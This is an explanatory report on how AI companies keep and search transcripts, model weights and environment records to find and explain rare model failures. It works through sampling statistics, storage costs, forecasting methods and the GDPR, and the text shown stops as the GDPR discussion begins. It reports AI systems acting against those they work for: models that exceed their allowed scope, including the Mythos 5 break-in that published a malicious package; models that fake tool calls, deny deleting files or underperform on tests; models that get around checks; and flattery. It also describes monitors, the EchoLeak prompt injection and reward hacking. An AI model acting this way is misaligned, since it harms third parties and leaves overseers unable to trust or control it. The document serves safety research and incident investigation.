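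Fortunately, Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the eleven months and mark harmful biological content. Claude marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately trying to get harmful answers.
- 62 had neither explanation.

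Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 of the deliberate exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on material with both harmless and harmful uses.

Unlike the company described earlier, which keeps a classifier's score after deleting the text, Anthropic had no scores but still had the text. It could therefore score the conversations with a newer model than any it had when the first ones took place. Under a 30-day limit, it would have had only about the last month of text, or roughly 12 million of the 133 million exchanges if traffic had been steady.

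Claude read only the users' messages, which suits a search for misuse. To look for misalignment, it would also have to read the model's messages, which it could do if Anthropic still has the transcripts.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The second conclusion seems right, because a company that relies on flags needs a way to notice when they stop arriving, and Anthropic apparently had none for these platforms for eleven months.

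### Searching users' conversations

The searches described so far covered Anthropic's staff, contractors or tests, but the company has also searched ordinary users' chats, under tighter restrictions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the model could be "disempowering" people. By this they meant that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs about reality, lead them to adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their values.

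The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without exposing them, to rate each conversation's potential for these harms and group similar cases. They then worked from summaries of the groups. In one group, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. In others, it endorsed elaborate beliefs about persecution, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

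Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable were more common, appearing in about one in 300, or about 5,000 conversations. The potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

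These rates estimate potential harm, because the researchers usually could not see what a user went on to believe or do. Some users did come back and say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single chats, so someone who grew more dependent on Claude over six months and 200 conversations would appear as 200 separate cases, most of them probably mild.

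Retention matters most for finding out whether the problem is getting worse. To do this well, a researcher would compare random samples of ordinary conversations from different months. By late 2025, nobody could draw a complete sample from late 2024, because Anthropic had removed the chats users deleted from its systems within about 30 days. People may be especially likely to delete conversations about a breakup or a mental breakdown, so the surviving chats could give a misleading picture. Anthropic could have avoided this by setting aside a random sample each month, but that would have meant keeping some chats that users had asked it to delete.

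For their historical comparison, Sharma and colleagues instead used conversations on which users had given feedback, which Anthropic keeps for years. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to the new models. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. A random sample of conversations from each month would have ruled out the first explanation but not the second.

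Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation, so a company that looked for this problem by reading complaints would miss much of it.

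## How many transcripts does it take to catch a rare failure, and what does storing them cost?

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations, which was enough to study harms that occur about once in 1,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million probably wouldn't appear among them. The number of transcripts a company needs depends mainly on how rare the failure is, and basic probability gives a reasonable estimate.

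Suppose an AI service handles 100 million conversations a month, and in one of every 10 million the model deletes a user's files and then denies it. That makes an average of ten failures a month.

### The chance of finding at least one

Whether the company finds any of them depends on four numbers:

- N, the number of interactions
- p, the failure rate
- r, the share of transcripts that the company keeps
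- s, the scanner's hit rate, meaning the share of stored failures that an automated scan flags

A conversation leads to a discovery only if the model fails, the company keeps the transcript and the scanner flags it. If these events are independent, the probability of all three is p × r × s. The probability that a conversation leads to no discovery is then 1 − prs, and the probability that none of the N conversations does is (1 − prs)^N. So the chance of finding at least one failure is:

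**1 − (1 − prs)^N**

For rare failures, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−Nprs), so it depends only on Nprs, the average number of failures found. An average of 0.1 gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one, 1 gives 63%, and 3 gives 95%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) uses the same formula, without r and s, for a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. Such a model averages one harmful answer a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

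In the running example, a company that keeps every transcript stores an average of ten failures a month, and the chance that a month contains none is about one in 22,000. If the company keeps a random 1% instead, it stores a million transcripts a month with an average of 0.1 failures, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to keep 30% of its traffic or collect 1% samples for 30 months.

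OpenAI's researchers face this limit when they rerun old conversations through a new model before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) warn that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in 10 million is unlikely to appear in a million simulated conversations.

The formula is too optimistic when the company doesn't choose transcripts at random. If it keeps only conversations flagged for misuse, for example, r could be close to zero for failures in innocent users' conversations. Failures may also cluster in one place, such as a business with unusual software. If all ten come from that business, a random sample of 1% of conversations has a 10% chance of containing at least one failure. A random sample of 1% of customers has only a 1% chance of including the business, though it would then contain all ten.

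### What an empty search proves

If a reviewer checks n transcripts and the true failure rate is p, the probability of finding no failures is about e^(−np), which falls below 5% once np exceeds 3. This is the basis of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when a reviewer finds no failures in n transcripts.

If the company checked its 1% sample and found no failures, it could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below three in a million. That limit is 30 times the true rate in the example and would allow up to 300 failures a month across the whole service. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognised only 80% of them, the limit would rise to 3.75 in a million.

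One case may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of about 700,000 conversations would reliably recognize a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average and would very likely contain at least ten. The file-deleting model would need two full months of traffic to produce 20 cases on average.

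Measuring the rate takes even more data. If the company finds ten failures in one month, the true monthly average could plausibly be from about 5 to 18. Measuring it to within roughly 20% would take about 100 cases, or ten months of complete transcripts.

### Eight real cases among 10,000 false alarms

Nobody can read 100 million conversations a month, so the company has to use a scanner. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 conversations that contain no failure. Each month it would catch eight real failures and wrongly flag about 10,000 other conversations, so a reviewer would read about 1,250 flagged transcripts for each real failure.

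Sampling doesn't improve the ratio of real cases to false alarms. A 1% sample would yield an average of 0.08 real cases and 100 false alarms. For half of the flags to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 12.5 million conversations.

Real monitors can produce far more false alarms than this. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), automated monitors flagged very roughly 1% of the company's internal traffic. A second stage removed about 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers read around 50 transcripts a week. At a 1% flagging rate, the service in the example would produce a million flags a month. If a second stage removed 95% of them, 50,000 would remain, and reading those at 50 a week would take about 19 years.

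With the scanner assumed here, a similar second stage would leave about 500 false alarms, which a few people could read, but it would also miss some real failures. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, its second stage surfaced four. At that rate, six or seven of the ten failures here would reach a reviewer, though five transcripts are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

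### How the retention window changes the odds

If the model is still deleting files when somebody looks, a 30-day store will contain about ten cases. Keeping transcripts longer would provide more cases and show when the problem began. The retention period matters most when the failures have stopped before anyone looks, for example because the company withdrew the model.

Suppose the model was in service for a month and nobody looked for this failure until later. Nobody knows how long such delays usually are, so the table assumes that they average 120 days and that the search is equally likely to start on any given day if it hasn't already. For simplicity, the table treats all the failures as if they happened on the same day. The scanner's hit rate is 80%.

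| Retention window | Failure rate of 1 in 10 million, everything kept | Failure rate of 1 in 10 million, 1% kept | Failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% | 2% | 22% |
| 90 days | 53% | 4% | 53% |
| 180 days | 78% | 6% | 78% |
| 1 year | 95% | 7% | 95% |
| 2 years | Over 99% | 8% | Over 99% |

*Chance of finding at least one failure, with assumed delays.*

The results depend heavily on the assumed average delay. A 30-day window would succeed 63% of the time if the average delay were 30 days, and 8% of the time if it were a year. An average of 120 days is plausible, given that known delays in Anthropic's own tests ranged from 72 days to as much as eight months.

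For any plausible delay, though, the best design depends on the failure rate. A small sample kept for two years is excellent for catching failures that occur once in 100,000 conversations but nearly useless for those that occur once in 10 million. A company that wants to catch both could keep every conversation for 30 days and a random 1% for two years. The sample would contain 24 million conversations at any time, about a quarter as many as the 30-day store.

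### How much private data do common failures need?

Many failures are far more common than one in 10 million, and researchers may not always need private transcripts to study them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this at OpenAI using WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from users who agreed to release them.

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had each of five OpenAI models write a new final answer to each one. Another model graded the answers in 19 categories, such as hateful content, made-up facts and lies about tool use. They compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

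The WildChat test covered 100,000 answers, so the lowest nonzero failure rate it could measure was one in 100,000, or 0.001%. By the rule of three, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. The file-deleting failure is 100 times rarer than one in 100,000.

The public prompts predicted production rates better than one might expect from chats that were two to three years old. Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, across categories whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to tell whether the rate of a particular failure has doubled in a new model. The test also detected "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

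With WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agentic work, such as misrepresenting whether a task was complete, than for the other categories. This is not surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

Recent private conversations gave modestly better predictions. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from OpenAI's own recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. They used only chats from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business and API traffic, so the comparison does not show how much private data would help with business agents.

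More transcripts don't fix every error either. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute this mostly to differences between their test setup and the real service. Across all 20 categories, their predictions were no better on average than assuming each failure would be as common as in the previous model, though they were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

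For ordinary chatbots, a few hundred thousand recent conversations seem enough to track failures that occur at least once in tens of thousands of answers, and public data can give a rough first estimate. The reasons to keep far more private data are rarer failures and agents. A sample of 200,000 conversations would contain, on average, 0.02 cases of the file-deleting failure.

### Forecasting from near misses

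A company could also try to estimate how likely a rare failure is from a sample that doesn't contain it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by measuring each prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that the prompt produces the behavior. A model's answers vary at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try might get a harmful one on the thousandth.

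The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small sample and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher. These points often lie close to a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. Finally, they extend the line to estimate the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a.

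In a hypothetical example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, as it did from −8 to −6, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−4.5, or one in 32,000. The riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 2,400. A company could estimate these probabilities before the model had failed.

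In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method. However, multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real files.

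Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source and did not test what happens when users' behavior changes. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a 1% sample to the full month is two orders of magnitude, so the running example would be within that range if the sample were representative.

The main problem is getting a representative sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic WildChat prompts to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250.

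They explain how a rare kind of prompt can cause such errors. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind. A sample of 250 will probably contain none, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The larger set probably contains some, and those prompts can lie far above the line. If the file-deleting failure requires a combination of software that appears in one conversation in 10 million, researchers may learn nothing about it from near misses in ordinary conversations.

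Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result, estimating the probability of harm for each prompt with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. Their estimates also predicted the average and worst-case harm on prompts they had not tested. The method needs access to the model's internals, which an AI company has for its own models.

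Their work also shows why transcripts of safe conversations can be useful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A company that has kept a prompt can rerun it thousands of times and find a failure that the original user never saw.

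Other methods don't need users' prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts and move step by step toward those that produce worse behavior. They can estimate the probability of a severe behavior with as few as 200 evaluations, but they caution that this is not an estimate of how often the behavior happens in real use. Estimating that frequency would still require a representative sample of users' prompts.

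### What it costs

The cost depends mainly on how long the transcripts are. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates 10 kilobytes of web text with about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and gives an example of an hour-long coding session with 65,000 tokens. The table assumes these are the sizes of a typical chat and a typical agent session. It uses AWS's standard storage prices, which Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists as $0.023 per gigabyte a month, falling to $0.021 above 500 terabytes.

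| For one month's 100 million records | Chats | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the text for a month | $23 (1 terabyte) | $600 (26 terabytes) |
| One scan with Claude Haiku 5.5 | $12,500 | $325,000 |
| One scan with Claude Opus 5.5 | $500,000 | $13 million |
| Storing all activations for a month | $7 million (330 petabytes) | $180 million (8.5 exabytes) |

Storing text is cheap. Even if the company kept agent sessions for a year, it would pay about $7,000 a month. Careless logging can cost much more, because an agent typically resends its whole history to the model at every step. A company that saved every request of a 100-step session in full would store roughly 50 times as much text as the session contains.

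Archive storage costs less per gigabyte but is poorly suited to chats. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, each file in its cheapest archive adds 40 kilobytes of billable data, four times the size of the chat. The company could avoid most of this by packing thousands of chats into one file, but it would then have to rewrite the file whenever a user asked it to delete a chat. AWS also bills each archived file for at least 180 days, so deleting chats after 30 days would save little.

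Scanning costs far more than storage. The table uses Anthropic's half-price rates for work that can wait, and counts only the text the scanner reads. If Haiku wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each chat, the cost of that scan would double. An AI company that runs its own models would pay less than these prices. But each newly discovered behavior may require another scan, and scanning a year of agent sessions would cost $3.9 million even with Haiku.

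The company can save money by scanning in two stages, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. If Haiku went first in the running example, Opus would need to read only about 10,000 flagged transcripts, which would cost $50 for chats or $1,300 for agent sessions. Human review may cost more than the Haiku scan. At five minutes per flagged chat and $100 an hour, it would cost about $83,000.

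Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers use them to investigate why a model acted as it did, but storing them all is hardly realistic. The table assumes a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, and two bytes per number. The activations for one token then take up 1.3 megabytes, compared with about four bytes for its text.

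The company doesn't need to store the activations if it still has the exact text and the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats a model's activations as a function of its input text. Running the same weights on the same tokens should therefore reproduce the activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. At the list price for Opus input, rerunning all 10,000 flagged chats would cost about $100. The company would need every token the model processed, including its instructions and reasoning, because a summary would produce different activations.

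Storage prices leave out the harm done if transcripts leak. Chats can contain medical and family secrets, and agent sessions can contain passwords, source code and clients' records. Suppose the month's 100 million chats had a 1% chance of being stolen each year, and a theft did an average of $1 of harm per chat. The expected harm would be $1 million a year, compared with $276 for storage. Both assumptions are invented, but the expected harm would have to be thousands of times smaller before storage cost more.

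Legal exposure also grows with the archive. Courts can order a company to hand over transcripts, and the company has to pay people to find, review and redact them. It must also secure every copy and be able to find a user's data when the law requires deletion.

Keeping fewer transcripts reduces these risks, but it can also make failures harder to find, depending on how rare they are. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, keeping a random 1% of transcripts instead of all of them hardly changes the company's chance of finding a case. If it occurs once in 10 million, the same cut lowers that chance by about 90%.

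## What must be kept besides the text to explain a failure?

A transcript is usually enough to find a failure, because it shows what the model did. Explaining why the model did it usually takes experiments on the same model under similar conditions. Anthropic had the transcripts of three break-ins when it published an explanation of them in July 2026, but it withdrew that explanation in September.

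### One action, several possible causes

Suppose an AI company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it would probably get around the filter, and the company would need more expensive protections. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which gives this example, reserves "misalignment" for cases in which the model knew it was violating the user's intent, so harm it caused unknowingly would count as a mistake.

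Mistakes can look a lot like misalignment. The essay collects ten worrying cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic in the results it received. This looked like deception, but the model had apparently taken the planted text for the kind of attack it was trained to ignore. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, often because it read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to get low ones. UK AISI, which also tested Mythos 5, likewise warns that a model may delete important material because of conflicting instructions. The essay selected its cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often the innocent explanation is right.

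Researchers have only recently begun to investigate such cases systematically, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". They usually start with the reasoning trace, which *Why did my model do that* recommends for forming first guesses about how the model understood its situation. They then test those guesses by changing the prompt or the environment. *Model Incrimination* applies this method to six test environments. Because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, it relies on agreement between separate experiments.

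### What a reconstruction needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts accident-investigation methods from aviation and other industries and sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the framework does not assume that agents think like people.

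Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The software around the model failed to filter the email, which is a system factor, and the malicious email in the inbox is a contextual one. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public accounts of the flaw don't include the prompts or reasoning traces that could help investigators tell which.

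Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep three kinds of record:

- Activity logs, which contain the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and session identifiers.
- System documentation, including a change log for each new version that covers its training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding software.
- Tool information, including what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

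Change logs are useful because changes that look harmless individually can cause a problem together. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users. OpenAI said the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, much as Anthropic keeps API traffic for 30 days, and extending it if an investigation begins. An extension can't help if nobody notices the failure before the default period ends, and Anthropic's January and April break-ins went unnoticed for months. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as buying things through a user's account, which seems more useful for such cases.

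The table lists the main items an investigator needs to reconstruct an agent's session.

| Item | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint, the saved version of the model's weights | Would the same model do it again? What would stop it? |
| System prompt | What did the developer or deployer ask for, and what did they forbid? |
| Tool definitions and results | What could the model do, and what did it see after each action? |
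| Reasoning trace | What reasons did the model give, and which explanations are worth testing? |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much answers vary | How often would the model do this under the same conditions? |
| Records of context compaction | Which text did the model have at each step? |
| Subagent sessions | Which model took the action, and on what instructions? |
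| Network logs | Which outside machines did the agent reach? |
| State of the environment, including files, accounts and running machines | Was the task possible, and what did the agent change? |

In context compaction, the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary when the session grows too long for the model to process at once. The model then continues from the summary. An investigator who replays the full history would therefore give the model text it no longer had at the time.

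The state of the environment can explain why an agent left its task. One of Anthropic's research models began exploring the internet after the machine it was supposed to attack, which had been set to run for only 24 hours, shut down automatically. In the January case, an early Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving the target an address that another machine was using. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it, and it tried seven more times.

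Each action also needs a timestamp so that investigators can match it with records from other systems. The transcripts of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had only approximate start and end times for each run, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to estimate the times in between. Companies should also write records where agents cannot alter them, since agents had faked some tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

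### What Mythos 5 wrote, and what Anthropic concluded

The break-in by Claude Mythos 5 is the best-documented example of how these items help. Early in the transcript, the model read that an employee of the fictional target company would regularly install a Python package that was not yet on PyPI, the public registry. Around action 67 of 1,881, it committed to publishing a malicious package under that name. It then spent most of the session trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

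At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but decided it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this account and so attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure. In September, after running several experiments, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said.

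In one, it took the tool results out of the transcript and showed each one separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated the results as real only about 1% of the time, treated them as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and ignored the question the other 27%.

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the session. Some of the gap may be reasonable. The original model was working on a task with a prompt from Anthropic that ruled out internet access, while the copies saw each result without that context and were answering a direct question. The comparison is good evidence that context changed how the model read the results, but it doesn't prove on its own that the model was reasoning in bad faith.

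This experiment needed the full tool results and the same model. It could not have been run from Claude Code's default central log, which leaves out tool results.

### Questioning the model partway through

Anthropic also simulated interrupting the session to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It stopped the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person, and had the model answer. This method requires the exact checkpoint and everything in the model's context at each point, including its earlier reasoning.

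Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The share of answers that acknowledged a possible effect also jumped from almost nothing to about 40% after the software compacted the context for the second time, around action 1,690. Anthropic notes the jump but doesn't explain it. The compaction summary may have dropped some of the model's earlier arguments that it was in a simulation. Investigators would need that summary as well as the rest of the transcript to check this.

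The model's answers also varied with how Anthropic asked the question. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

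These contradictions are a good reason not to rely on any single answer. But they also make the method's results hard to interpret, because an investigator who asks a leading question may get the answer they expect.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling relies less on the model's account of itself. Anthropic went back to a point in the transcript, edited the text, and reran the model to see whether it acted differently. Anthropic did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and at action 67, just before the model committed to the upload.

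Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. At action 67, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays whether Anthropic added signs of a real system, signs of a fake one, or nothing.

If an honest mistake about the simulation had been the only cause, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have made the model more careful. It did not, and this is probably the study's most important result, because it separates what the model wrote from what it did.

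Mythos 5 behaved differently when told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet. After Anthropic added a line saying so, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic then tested whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect hours later, and this would be hard to discover by reading the original transcript.

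Resampling also weakened a more hopeful conclusion from July. Anthropic had pointed out that the internal research model, the newest model in the incidents, stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. The model might still have stopped later in the other replays, but Anthropic couldn't tell how likely that was.

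Claude Opus 4.7's behavior needed a different explanation. The model had already written that its target was a real company, and extra evidence of this made no difference. But when Anthropic added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the model touched the real site in 23% of replays, down from about 69%. A direct note from the operator reduced this to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, so clearer limits in the prompt might have prevented its attack.

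### Reading the activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and their activations. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions. The "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Both tools need the exact checkpoint and text, which a company can use to recompute the activations later.

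Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, even though nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of text positions when the model was calling its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar passages.

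This is weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. Autoencoders can produce made-up output, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In the study, AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. Future tools may do better, and companies could then apply them to old incidents.

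### How the explanation changed

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to both the faulty test setup and two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

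The new explanation fits the experiments better than the July one, but Mythos 5's behavior is not clearly either a mistake or misalignment in the essay's terms. It stopped its original plan when it had no room for doubt, which suggests that its claims about a simulation were not just a cover story. But it also continued after writing that real harm was possible. A person who did that would be reckless even if they sincerely thought harm was unlikely.

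Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but a checkpoint saved midway through training helped it test one possibility. It had trained both the released Mythos 5 and another version from that checkpoint. The other version got more exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits, such as tasks that reward it for giving up when something legitimately blocks its way. In simulated tests, the released model scored about 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version about 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. A company that kept only its released models could not run this comparison later.

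The experiments have several weaknesses. In replays that lasted more than one turn, another Claude model made up the tool results, which may have differed from what the real systems would have returned. The replays also started partway through, so a model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing the existing transcript. Anthropic relied heavily on models to grade the answers. Its staff read flagged outputs, but there were too many to check every one. A grader that is consistently too strict would distort every percentage, though it would affect comparisons such as 90% against 40% much less.

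Anthropic tried to avoid the problem of partial replays by building similar exercises and running them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. But the exercises were simulations, so a model that called them simulations was correct, and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The results suggest that the newer model is better, but they can't show how often either model would take such actions in ordinary use.

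### When the model, the reasoning or the outside world is gone

If a company deletes a model after retiring it, investigators can no longer question or resample it. A newer model is a poor substitute. When Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in only about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. An investigator who had only Opus 5 might have concluded that the original action was very unlikely.

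Old weights are cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and cost about $46 a month at the AWS storage price used earlier. Protecting the weights from theft and maintaining software that can still run them probably costs more. The early version of Opus 4.6 was still available for Anthropic to question months after its January break-in, so companies can evidently keep and run even versions they never released. Investigators also need permission to run the model, and OpenAI restricted that permission for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

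Hidden or summarised reasoning makes it harder to know what to test. According to Anthropic, one reason Mythos 5 gave for thinking it was in a simulation was that the computers' clocks showed 2026. A summary might have included only the model's conclusion that its environment was simulated, and few investigators would then have thought to test whether the date mattered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace readable reasoning, because investigators use the reasoning to decide which questions to ask. Most deployers can't use it this way because they never receive the full reasoning in readable form.

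Investigators should also be able to separate the reasoning from the actions. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

The environment is often the hardest part to restore. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for a replay. It describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had to save a small change to a software library. An automatic check blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors, and sometimes complained in its reasoning about how much work the fixes would take. The researchers suspected laziness, so they reduced the number of errors, and the model cheated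 less often. To run that test, they needed the library's files as well as the conversation.

A file snapshot doesn't include outside services. Mythos 5's package is no longer on PyPI, and websites, prices and accounts keep changing. An investigator can have another model imitate the missing services, but if the imitation is unconvincing, the model under investigation may realize it is in a simulation.

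## What does the law require to be deleted, and what does it require to be kept?

An investigator can't use even a complete transcript if the law made the company delete it or forbids the investigator to read it. In the European Union, the main law on both points is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people there. It requires a company to decide what it needs personal data for and to delete the data once that purpose no longer requires it, but it sets no maximum retention period in days.

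Laws that make companies keep records of AI use are newer and much narrower. The best-known ones, in the EU's AI Act, did not yet apply in December 2026.

### The GDPR, article by article

Suppose a woman in Spain asks a chatbot how to help her brother, who has depression. The AI company wants to keep the conversation for two years as part of a random sample of chats it uses to look for rare failures.

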